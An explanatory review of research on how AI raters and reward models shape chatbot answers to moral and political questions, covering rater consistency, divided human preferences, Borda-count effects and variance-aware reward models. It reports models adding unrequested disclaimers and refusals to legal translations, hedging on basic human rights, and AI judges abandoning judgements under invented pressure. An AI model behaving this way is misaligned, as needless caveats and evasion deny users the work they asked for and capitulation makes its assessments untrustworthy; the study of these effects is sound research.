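AI raters don't always agree even when they are only describing an answer. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three AI raters checked translations and summaries of legal material. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98), but agreed less on whether it had added a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80).

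Judging whether an answer commits to a position is harder than judging which side it takes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared a person's labels for replies to moral dilemmas with labels from Claude Opus and a GPT model. The person's label matched Opus's in 87.9% of 116 cases and GPT's in 78.3% of 120. The mismatches were mainly about whether the reply had committed at all. When both raters found a commitment, the person and Opus always agreed on the side, and the person and GPT disagreed only once.

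Each model agreed with itself far more often than it agreed with the person. When the researchers reversed the order of the labels, Opus changed 2 of 2,269 labels and GPT changed 9 of 2,304. Asking either model again would therefore have done almost nothing to identify the cases that the person labeled differently. A developer who used these models to count how often a chatbot gives verdicts would get a consistent count from each model, but the two counts would differ.

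### Repetition and pressure

*Jagged Judges* tested how well AI raters hold to their judgements. Researchers at Meta gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 judging tasks on safety, toxicity, AI-written text and political answers. They first recorded each model's judgement without any pressure. Then they repeated the request, added 64 random characters to it, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. They didn't reword the requests, because rewording can change what a rater is supposed to judge. Across all tasks, these variations changed between 2% and 9% of a model's judgements.

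Next, they challenged the judgements in conversations of up to ten turns. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to three invented reviewers who all disagreed. In the hardest test, another model read the conversation and wrote a new argument at every turn.

The raters judged hedging in answers to political prompts, such as questions about whether the model would support a given position. They either labelled an answer as hedged or not, or scored it from 1 to 5. A change in score generally counted only if it was at least two points.

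| What the researchers did | Hedged-or-not label changed | Five-point score changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Added random characters | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Reversed the order of two arguments | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Expressed mild doubt | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| Gave a counterargument | 30.1% | 11.3% |
| Cited an invented expert | 39.1% | 16.1% |
| Cited three invented reviewers | 54.0% | 31.6% |
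| Rotated these four challenges | 48.4% | 30.6% |
| Let another model argue back | 64.0% | 71.9% |

The raters almost never changed a hedging judgement when asked again, but many did when somebody disagreed. The last row is higher partly because it counts a judgement as changed if any of three models persuaded the rater to change it. Models also varied widely. Averaged over the six kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its labels for whether an answer was hedged, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%.

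The changes mostly went in opposite directions on the two scales. About 88% of the changed labels moved towards "hedged", but only 28% of the changed scores moved towards more hedging. The researchers suspect that a five-point scale makes gradual movement easier. The definition of "hedged" may also matter, because an answer with a single caveat can count as hedged, so a challenger only has to point one out. On the five-point scale, an answer with one minor caveat scores only 2.

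Political answers have no reference labels for hedging, so these changes can't be classed as mistakes or corrections. On the five datasets with reference labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the label, and 70% did when another model argued back. Some of this is expected, because a rater that starts out mostly right has more correct judgements to change than incorrect ones.

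The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the share of judgements that changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. They didn't run the same test on people, so it is unclear whether human raters would hold out longer than the AI raters against three invented reviewers.

Most training pipelines ask a rater once and never challenge its answer, so the most relevant result for training is that judgements almost never changed when the question was simply repeated. Hedging scores are therefore reproducible, but the results under pressure suggest that this reproducibility should not be treated as confidence. A simpler warning sign was disagreement among the nine models before any pressure, which predicted unstable judgements better than repeating the question to one model did. In one safety dataset, AI raters also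 changed their judgements under pressure more often on items that had divided human annotators.

### Would a consistent rater draw a better boundary?

The argument for AI raters is that people's ratings of moral answers are noisy, so a rater that always makes the same choice should more clearly separate questions that call for a verdict from those that call for a survey of views. But such a rater can be consistently wrong.

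Lukassen and colleagues measure the two properties separately. The consistency rate, $CR$, is the share of prompts on which a rater makes the same choice when it receives the identical prompt again. The robustness rate, $RR$, is the share on which it makes the same choice after an irrelevant change, such as a fake citation in the worse answer. The effect of the irrelevant change is then

$$E = CR - RR$$

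A rater with a consistency rate of 98% and a robustness rate of 60% has an $E$ of 38 points, but repeating the original prompt would reveal almost nothing wrong with it.

The researchers applied this measure to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted choice instead of writing text. These models were more consistent than the 2026 language models in the same experiment and 37 times cheaper, but more biased. Each showed bias in three to eight of the 12 tests. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Several also chose an answer because the prompt claimed most people preferred it.

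Those tests of tone used mathematics and science questions, where tone shouldn't matter. On the dementia question, a gentle tone may be part of a good answer. But a rater that rejects a clear verdict because it sounds sad would make that mistake consistently.

Collecting more labels would not correct an AI rater's fixed preference for surveys. If careful comparisons favour the verdict for the daughter, human raters who reverse some of their labels at random will still favour it overall, but the AI rater would never choose it. The AI rater's labels would look much more consistent than the human ones, and a reward model trained on them would learn a strong, mistaken preference for surveys.

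The bias may also come from earlier ratings. Language models used as raters have usually had preference training themselves. If past raters rewarded cautious answers, a model trained on their choices may reward caution in the next chatbot, which may later become a rater too. Pasch warns that this loop could entrench one view of responsible behaviour, but he did not observe any model's training, so it remains a hypothesis. Wedgwood and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-5.1, which chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did, although its stricter treatment of harmful requests probably explains some of the gap.

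One good defense of AI raters is that people's choices aren't the standard of correctness either. Pasch notes that a refusal users dislike may still protect a child or meet a legal duty. When an AI rater and a person disagree about an answer on abortion, their ratings alone don't show which of them judged better.

A stable bias is also easier to find and correct than an erratic one. Lukassen and colleagues sent each rater more than 13,000 altered prompts, too many for a human rater to work through. Cao and colleagues corrected their raters' priorities by learning new weights for the attributes from reference labels, while leaving each model's judgements of those attributes unchanged. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 raters improved. For four raters, 256 labels from each dataset were enough to beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels. But the method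 needs reference labels that reflect the right priorities. On the dementia question, somebody would first have to decide whether directness should outweigh balance, and human raters disagree about that.

The best reply is that moral questions have no answer key, so consistency may be the most anyone can ask of a rater. This has some merit if consistency means treating similar questions alike. If a rater prefers a survey of views on abortion but a verdict on the death penalty, there should be a reason for the difference. Repeating a comparison doesn't test for one, because a rater could make the same choice every time on each question without any reason for treating the two differently. The stable weights that Cao and colleagues found are better evidence because they carry over from one set of pairs to another, but they average over every topic in the data.

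Developers could test this more directly by having several AI raters compare three answers to the dementia question, one surveying the different views, one permitting the lie and one condemning it. They would keep the answers similar in length and tone, show each pair in both orders, and repeat the test on similar dilemmas. If a rater always chose the permissive verdict over the survey, and the survey over the condemning verdict, its choices would be consistent across repetitions but would show a preference for a particular moral view rather than for verdicts in general.

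## What a reward model learns when raters are divided

Suppose raters prefer an answer that surveys different views to one that gives a verdict in 58% of comparisons on some moral question. As with the win rates in PRISM, the labels might come from raters who all lean slightly towards surveys or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences. A reward model would learn the same scores in either case.

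### Wavering raters, firm camps and hidden ties

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis can tell these cases apart if the labels are anonymous and raters must always choose a winner. It is also possible that many raters have no preference and pick at random because they can't record a tie. Each group of raters in this table would produce the same 58%:

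| Raters | Survey wins | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the survey 58% of the time | 58% | 49% | 49% | 0% |
| 58% always pick the survey and 42% always pick the verdict | 58% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 16% always pick the survey and 84% pick at random | 58% | 49% | 42% | 84% |

Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the rows differ only in the last two columns. Developers can fill in those columns by asking some raters the same question twice and letting some record a tie. Saravanan and colleagues show that

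$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater disagrees with herself. The quantity $\tau$ is the variance, across raters, of a score that runs from −1 (always picks the verdict) to 1 (always picks the survey), with 0 for someone who picks each half the time. In the table, $\tau$ is 0 in the first row, 0.97 in the second and 0.13 in the third.

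The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first. A rater who remembers what she chose and wants to seem consistent will look firmer than she is, which is why the kidney studies shuffled their repeated pairs. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated raters. Repeats can also be hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with many comparisons may have few repeated ones from any one user.

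Developers need to know why labels are split because each cause calls for a different response. If everyone wavers, averaging more labels gives a better estimate of what people want. If there are two camps, the average describes neither, and someone has to decide whether to serve each camp separately or find one answer that suits both. If most raters have no preference, either answer will do.

### What divides raters

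Divided pairs are common in ordinary preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

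The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
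| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual taste, not mistakes. The datasets contain mostly everyday requests, so these percentages may not hold for moral questions. Length could still matter there, because a survey of views is usually longer than a flat verdict. Raters might therefore split over the two answers to the daughter without disagreeing about whether chatbots should give moral verdicts.

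Reading the answers can show what raters probably disagreed about, but not how firmly they held their preferences. Each rater judged a pair only once, so someone who chose the longer answer may consistently prefer detail or may just have had more time that day.

Evidence from hate speech labels makes it less likely that disagreement about values comes from carelessness. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led to their choice. On posts where workers split between hateful and offensive, 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words. These pairs had apparently noticed the same thing but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge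 that three raters per post are too few to separate lasting differences in where people draw the line from noise.

### Confident scores for divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give clearly different scores to two answers when raters agree and similar scores when they are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained several small reward models to see whether they did this, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

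One reward model learned to predict the raters' combined score, from 1 to 5, for each answer in HelpSteer2. Its predictions for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called it a tie. The model therefore scored the answers in divided pairs nearly as far apart as those in agreed pairs.

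Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem, even though it preserves the difference between a vote of three to one and a vote of four to none. That difference is lost when developers keep only the majority's choice. The researchers also tested whether a small difference in scores could show that raters were divided on a pair. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 that guessing would give, whether they were trained on majority labels or on all labels.

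This may be because a single score has to represent both how good an answer is and how much people agree about it. If raters usually prefer longer answers, the reward model will probably score a longer answer higher even on a prompt where raters are split over length.

AI raters have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI rater the instructions from a well-known benchmark, which allow it to call a tie. It named a winner in 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. When most people had called a tie, it named a winner only 42.6% of the time, so it could often recognise when two answers were equally good but not when they divided people. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often in divided pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%).

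On ambiguous requests, the AI rater also scored answers that covered several interpretations higher (8.48 out of 10) than answers that asked what the user meant (6.94). If the same holds for moral questions, an AI rater might prefer an answer that surveys possible situations to one that asks the daughter whether her mother forgets within minutes.

Muhumuza and colleagues found that classifiers trained on majority labels were also overconfident. When such a classifier mislabelled a post that raters had split between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%. Training on the proportion of votes for each label reduced this to 65%, and predicting each rater's label separately reduced it to 50%. Neither method made the classifier significantly more accurate on these posts, but accuracy meant matching the majority label, and a two-to-one majority is weak evidence that a label is correct.

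### An illustration with PARETO's averages

The calculation below uses PARETO's average approval scores to show how a reward model might learn a single preference from divided raters. It is only an illustration, because PARETO's participants never compared two answers.

According to Stray and colleagues, the answer that argued for the conservative side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals. The balanced answer scored 0.68 and 0.69. Suppose everyone in a camp values the two answers at that camp's averages. To turn these values into choices, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each rater's own values:

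$$P(\text{balanced wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(u_B-u_O))}$$

Here $u_B$ and $u_O$ are a rater's values for the balanced and the one-sided answer, both between 0 and 1. The sensitivity $k$ determines how reliably she chooses the answer she values more. This example uses $k=5$, as Gölz and colleagues do in one of their figures, although nobody has measured the right value for PARETO's participants.

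1. Conservatives value the balanced answer 0.06 less, so they choose it 42.6% of the time.
2. Liberals value it 0.21 more, so they choose it 74.1% of the time.
3. If the camps are equally large, the balanced answer wins 58.3% of comparisons.
4. A Bradley-Terry reward model reproduces this rate with a score difference of $\log(0.583/0.417)$, or 0.34.
5. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by $\exp(0.34/0.1)$, or about 29. The chatbot then gives the balanced answer about 97 times in 100.

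The difference of 0.34 matches neither group in the example, since on the same scale the difference is −0.30 for conservatives and 1.05 for liberals. Gölz and colleagues use the term "mythical user" for the imaginary person whose preferences best fit the pooled labels.

Who does the rating also affects the result. At this sensitivity, the one-sided answer wins only if conservatives make up more than about 76% of raters. This switch point depends on how noisy the raters are:

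| Sensitivity $k$ | Balanced answer wins, with equal camps | Share of conservatives above which the one-sided answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9% | 78% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 76% |
| 20 | 60.8% | 64% |
| 50 | 52.4% | 52% |
| No noise | 50.0% | 50% |

Noise matters because it makes the labels depend on how strongly raters feel. Conservatives mildly prefer the one-sided answer, so they often choose the other one. Liberals dislike the one-sided answer much more and reject it more reliably. If everyone always chose the answer they valued more, a mild preference would count as much as a strong one, and the larger group's preference would prevail. Average approval favours the one-sided answer only when conservatives exceed about 78% of raters, so noisy labels reflect average approval more closely than perfectly consistent ones do.

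This complicates the case for replacing inconsistent human raters with consistent AI raters. If each AI rater imitated one camp and always chose the answer that camp prefers, a camp with 51% of the raters would decide the outcome, however weak its preference.

The camps in this example would also be hard to find. A rater would contradict herself about 44% of the time, and two different raters would disagree about 49% of the time, which gives a $\tau$ of only 0.10. In one simulation, Saravanan and colleagues treated any value below 0.15 as noise to average away.

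Results also differ between issues, which PARETO's averages don't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was about a quarter lower than their approval of the answer that argued their case. If approval dropped by that much and the other numbers stayed the same, the two answers would win about equally often among raters split evenly between the two camps. A small change in the mix of raters could then determine which answer the chatbot learned to give.

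### Hidden context and the Borda count

When there are more than two possible answers, the result also depends on which answers raters compare. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day she rated the answers, and whether she was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

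They prove that a reward model trained on such comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is how many there are, and $p(a,b)$ is how often raters choose $a$ over $b$. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average chance of winning. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

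Suppose 100 raters with firm preferences judge three answers to the dementia question: a verdict permitting the lie, a verdict condemning it, and a survey.

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Permits the lie | Survey | Condemns the lie |
| 35 | Survey | Condemns the lie | Permits the lie |
| 10 | Condemns the lie | Survey | Permits the lie |

The permissive verdict beats each of the other answers 55 to 45. The survey loses to the permissive verdict by that margin but beats the condemning verdict 90 to 10. Its average win rate is therefore 67.5%, compared with 55% for the permissive verdict, so the reward model scores the survey highest. If the dataset had contained only those two answers, the permissive verdict would have scored higher.

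*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to datasets in which some answers appear more often than others. In this example, the survey ranks above the permissive verdict once condemning verdicts make up more than an eighth of the answers shown to raters. The chatbot's preference could therefore depend on how often an earlier model condemned the lie.

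Shirali and colleagues checked how often rankings would change in real opinion data, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups liked each response, then varied how often each response would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top response for 136 questions. The responses were multiple-choice options, not chatbot answers, but the results suggest that the problem can also occur outside invented examples.

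Pooling raters' preferences can also favour a compromise that nobody much wants. In another of their examples, a third of raters strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest Borda count, although people would be happier on average with either extreme. An answer that surveys both sides of a moral question could beat two opposing verdicts in the same way. In the PARETO illustration, however, the balanced answer also has higher average approval (about 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the one-sided answer), so this effect doesn't explain why it wins.

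Siththaranjan and colleagues find that pooled labels do rank answers by their average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This may be a fair approximation if raters are just tired or distracted, but it is a poor one for contested moral and political questions. PARETO's one-sided and balanced answers suggest that people differ much more over an answer that gives a verdict than over one that surveys the positions.

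When the condition fails, labels alone may not contain enough information to find the answer with the highest average value. Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst case when each rater supplies only one label. At a sensitivity of 5, any training method may achieve only about 40% of the best possible average value for some groups of raters. PARETO's averages are far from this worst case.

The Borda count also rewards raters for exaggerating. If 27 of the 55 raters who favour the permissive verdict pretended to like the survey least, the survey's average win rate would fall to 54% and their favourite would come first. Paid crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but users who vote on a chatbot's political answers might.

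### Acceptable answers that lose

Comparisons also don't show whether the losing answer was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge each answer on its own as acceptable or not. The study used 107 prompts about value-laden situations, with three answers to each prompt and three participants judging each answer.

For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. One prompt concerned showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two accepted another that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If developers kept only the most widely accepted answer, they would drop the second from the training target even though a majority accepted it.

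The 79% figure is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they read. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that participants were often willing to accept several answers, but not that a shared view lay behind each one. Their written reasons are better evidence of shared views.

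Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. Real reward models score the losing answers too, so a chatbot will keep giving some of them unless the penalty weight is small.

The researchers intended one answer to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the models didn't always write them that way. The study therefore can't show how often people would accept both a verdict and a survey of views, though its method could. If most people accepted both answers to the daughter, a label favouring either one would suggest a disagreement that hardly existed.

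### Predicting a mean and a variance

Instead of a single score, a reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the model gives every answer a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which describe a bell curve of the values different raters might assign. The chance that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

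where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the actual labels as probable as possible, as it adjusts the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training to also use ties and the strength of preferences. Their model draws a value for each answer and subtracts one from the other. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. They also allowed for raters who give similar values to similar answers.

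For example, suppose the values of the survey and the verdict are independent and have the same mean. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts ties 76% of the time and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the survey and 2 for the verdict, it predicts ties 19% of the time and a strong preference for each answer 23% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

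This model was much better than single scores at detecting divided pairs, and its accuracy in predicting the preferred answer was practically unchanged.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detecting division (AUROC) | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detecting division (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
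| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

An AUROC of 0.62 is still modest. It means the model would rate a pair that raters agreed on as more divided than a pair they disagreed on about 38% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 was somewhat better at detecting division (AUROC 0.65) but slightly less accurate (65.9%).

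Developers also can't tell from a high variance why raters disagreed. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard methods can't reliably use anonymous labels to estimate how much preferences vary between people. Developers need at least some pairs of labels known to come from the same person. Without them, a model can estimate the variance only by relying on assumptions such as the bell curve, and raters who were each unsure may look like two groups that disagree.

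Developers could use the predicted variance to find divided pairs, then remove them or examine them by hand. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for variance from each answer's score. They used HH-RLHF, in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. With the mean-and-variance model and the penalty, the rate fell to 20.3%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.4%.

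On moral questions, the same penalty would favour surveying the views over giving a verdict wherever people disagree about the verdict. It would have much less effect on "Was slavery wrong?", because nearly all raters would approve of a plain yes. Many people would want a chatbot to make roughly this distinction. But the penalty would also count against any verdict on the dementia question that divided raters, even if most of them thought the daughter needed a verdict.

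## Disclaimers, evasive balance and sudden opinions as learned behaviours

Chatbots often answer moral questions in ways few raters would ask for. They open with a stock disclaimer, survey the views on a question with a settled answer, or state a firm opinion that changes when someone rewords the question. Divided ratings could produce each habit, but so could a written company policy, example answers from an earlier stage of training, a tendency to agree with the user, or a system prompt (standing instructions the chatbot receives before the user's message).

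Researchers can easily rule out some of these causes by querying a model without a system prompt or leaving the user's own view out of the question. The effects of ratings are much harder to separate from those of policies and example answers, because a company that wants neutral answers may write a rule, commission neutral examples and tell its raters to reward neutrality, all at once.

### Disclaimers

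A chatbot might answer the dementia question like this: "As an AI, I have no personal opinions, and this is a very sensitive subject. No, it isn't wrong if the truth would only make her grieve again." The first sentence doesn't help the daughter, and the second contradicts it by giving an opinion.

A chatbot could learn to add disclaimers by habit because they are short and always worded much the same. Suppose raters slightly prefer careful answers to risky prompts, and those answers often contain a disclaimer. A reward model may then learn to reward the disclaimer more than the care. It may also associate the disclaimer with words that are common in risky prompts, such as "death" or "abuse", and the chatbot would then add it to harmless answers that involve death. A slight preference is enough to start this, since training can turn a behaviour that raters prefer 58% of the time into one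 that the chatbot shows 97% of the time.

Disclaimers made an answer less likely to win on Chatbot Arena, whether users or AI raters judged it. If models learned to add disclaimers from ratings, those raters probably had different instructions or saw a different mix of prompts.

Disclaimers also appear in tasks that don't call for an opinion. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of legal documents. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* tested five open models on these tasks with 100 disturbing extracts from the court's public criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences, each prepared in German, French, Italian and English. Each model received 15,600 requests. One summary by Gemma 4 began by calling the events a "horrific act" and ended with a note that the topic was deeply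 disturbing. The researchers worry that court staff could take such remarks as attempts to influence their view of the case.

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 added no disclaimers. The table shows how often the other three did.

| Model | Summaries | Translations | Translations into English | Translations into Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.2% | 26.5% | 41.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.7% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 4.5% |
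| Apertus 70B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 20.4% | 2.3% |

A clerk translating a ruling doesn't need a warning more in English than in Italian, so the difference between the languages suggests that the models learned when to add disclaimers from uneven training data. The researchers similarly conclude that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. They used no system prompt in this test, so that can't be the cause. But the safety training could have consisted of ratings, example answers or both.

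A system prompt can still suppress the habit, so removing disclaimers with one doesn't show where they came from. In a smaller test on Llama, a sentence identifying the court reduced disclaimers and halved refusals. A longer prompt that explicitly permitted sensitive content mainly reduced disclaimers.

Every extract was severe, so the results also can't show whether the models reacted to particular words or to what the passages described. Researchers could test this with harmless passages that use the same vocabulary, such as a statute that defines the offence. If the disclaimers appear there too, the models are reacting to the words.

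The best-known disclaimer is an older one, that an AI language model has no personal opinions or beliefs. In *AI in the Gray*, Vahid Ghafouri (2023) describes repeating political questionnaires that another researcher had given to ChatGPT in December 2022. The first version's answers had leaned towards the libertarian left, but later versions increasingly declined to take a position. When asked whether protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave this disclaimer and then summarised what economists think.

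Ratings could have caused this change, but OpenAI could just as well have decided that its chatbot should stop taking political sides, and Ghafouri's examples don't show which happened. A decision would probably produce a sudden change between versions on every topic it covered. Habits learned from ratings should be patchier, with more disclaimers on topics that resemble the rated prompts.

A model's disclaimer is also a poor guide to whether it will give a verdict. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet moral dilemmas from earlier experiments on people. The models occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences or capacity for direct decision-making, but asking them to choose one of the options was usually enough to get an answer. This doesn't prove that the disclaimer was false, because someone who really had no preference could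 also pick an option when pressed.

Researchers could test whether a reward model favours the disclaimer itself by scoring the same answer with and without it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) uses such pairs to study antithesis, because answers in ordinary preference data differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one clause. For disclaimers, the pairs should cover abortion, the dementia question, slavery and something harmless like gardening. If the disclaimer raised scores only on sensitive topics, that would support the explanation that chatbots learned it from ratings. If it lowered scores on every topic and the chatbot used it anyway, example answers or a policy would be more likely causes.

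### Evasive balance

Suppose someone asks whether members of an ethnic group should have the right to vote, and a chatbot replies, "This is a complex question. Supporters point to international law, while critics raise concerns about stability." The reply treats a basic right as open to debate, even though it looks even-handed.

Evasive balance could start with questions on which raters from opposing camps both accept an answer that surveys both sides. A reward model trained on those comparisons may give high scores to words like "supporters" and "critics" whenever a prompt mentions a nation, a minority or a conflict, even if the question is about human rights.

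The human-rights study by Javed and colleagues provides the most detailed measurements of this behaviour. They wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asked each one about every group. They counted any reference to an opposing view, even an implied one, as hedging, but did not count facts about how well a country protects the right in practice or general philosophical limits on the right. Two AI raters judged each reply, and it counted as a hedge only if both agreed.

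| Model | Groups for which it hedged at least once | Groups for which it failed to affirm a right at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

These percentages overstate how common hedging was, because they count a group even if the model hedged on only one of that group's 23 questions. Some models hedged on as many as six questions for the worst-affected groups.

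Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged for the most groups but rarely failed to affirm a right. For more than 50 groups, it must have hedged at least once while affirming every right it was asked about. Answering yes and then mentioning an opposing view is closer to giving a qualified verdict than to surveying opinions. It may still be objectionable when the question is whether a group should have a basic right, but it is a different fault from avoiding the question. GPT-4.1 Mini hedged for few groups and failed to affirm a right for about three times as many.

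Hedging showed statistically significant variation by group in four of the seven models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Javed and colleagues conclude that the group's identity mattered more than whether it had a state or how much conflict its country had seen. They measured how strongly each factor was associated with hedging using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. In these four models, V was between 0.23 and 0.31 for identity and below 0.1 for conflict and statelessness.

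V tends to be larger when there are more categories, which weakens this comparison. With 4,738 replies, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.21 for about 205 groups, but only about 0.03 for a handful of conflict levels. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.31, was far above the chance level for identity. Its hedging clearly varied with the group named, but the evidence that the other three models' hedging did so is weak.

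Adding "Given their history" to the questions had a more consistent effect, making all the models hedge for more groups. The phrase prompts the model to discuss past disputes, and texts about disputes usually present two sides, even though a group's history gives no reason to deny its members a fair trial. Asking whether a group should be *denied* a right had mixed effects, and some models defended the right more clearly than before.

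The models probably weren't tailoring their answers to the user's views, because the questions didn't reveal them. The consumer apps' system prompts shouldn't have affected the replies either, because the researchers used the models' public APIs instead of the apps. A company policy of staying neutral on political disputes could still explain why the models hedged most on elections and never on slavery or torture.

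Researchers could distinguish a rule from a habit by asking a model about the same right for two groups in similar disputes, choosing one group that comes up often in online arguments. A model following a rule should answer both questions the same way. If it had picked up a habit from ratings or other training text, it would probably hedge more about the group that people argue about more. Comparing its answers before and after preference training would then show whether ratings had added to the habit. Nobody seems to have done this with the human-rights questions, or repeated the study on 2026 models.

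On factual questions, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty. If ratings make chatbots evasive on moral questions, they would have to do so by rewarding the presentation of opposing views while penalising phrases like "I'm not sure", rather than by encouraging caution in general. The PRISM results roughly suggest this pattern.

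### Sudden opinions

A chatbot that surveys the arguments for and against lying to the mother may answer "No" if the daughter adds "Reply with one word." The instruction may only have ruled out the survey, leaving the chatbot to choose between two verdicts it would otherwise seldom give. The "No" may therefore not be its real opinion, even if the daughter thinks it is.

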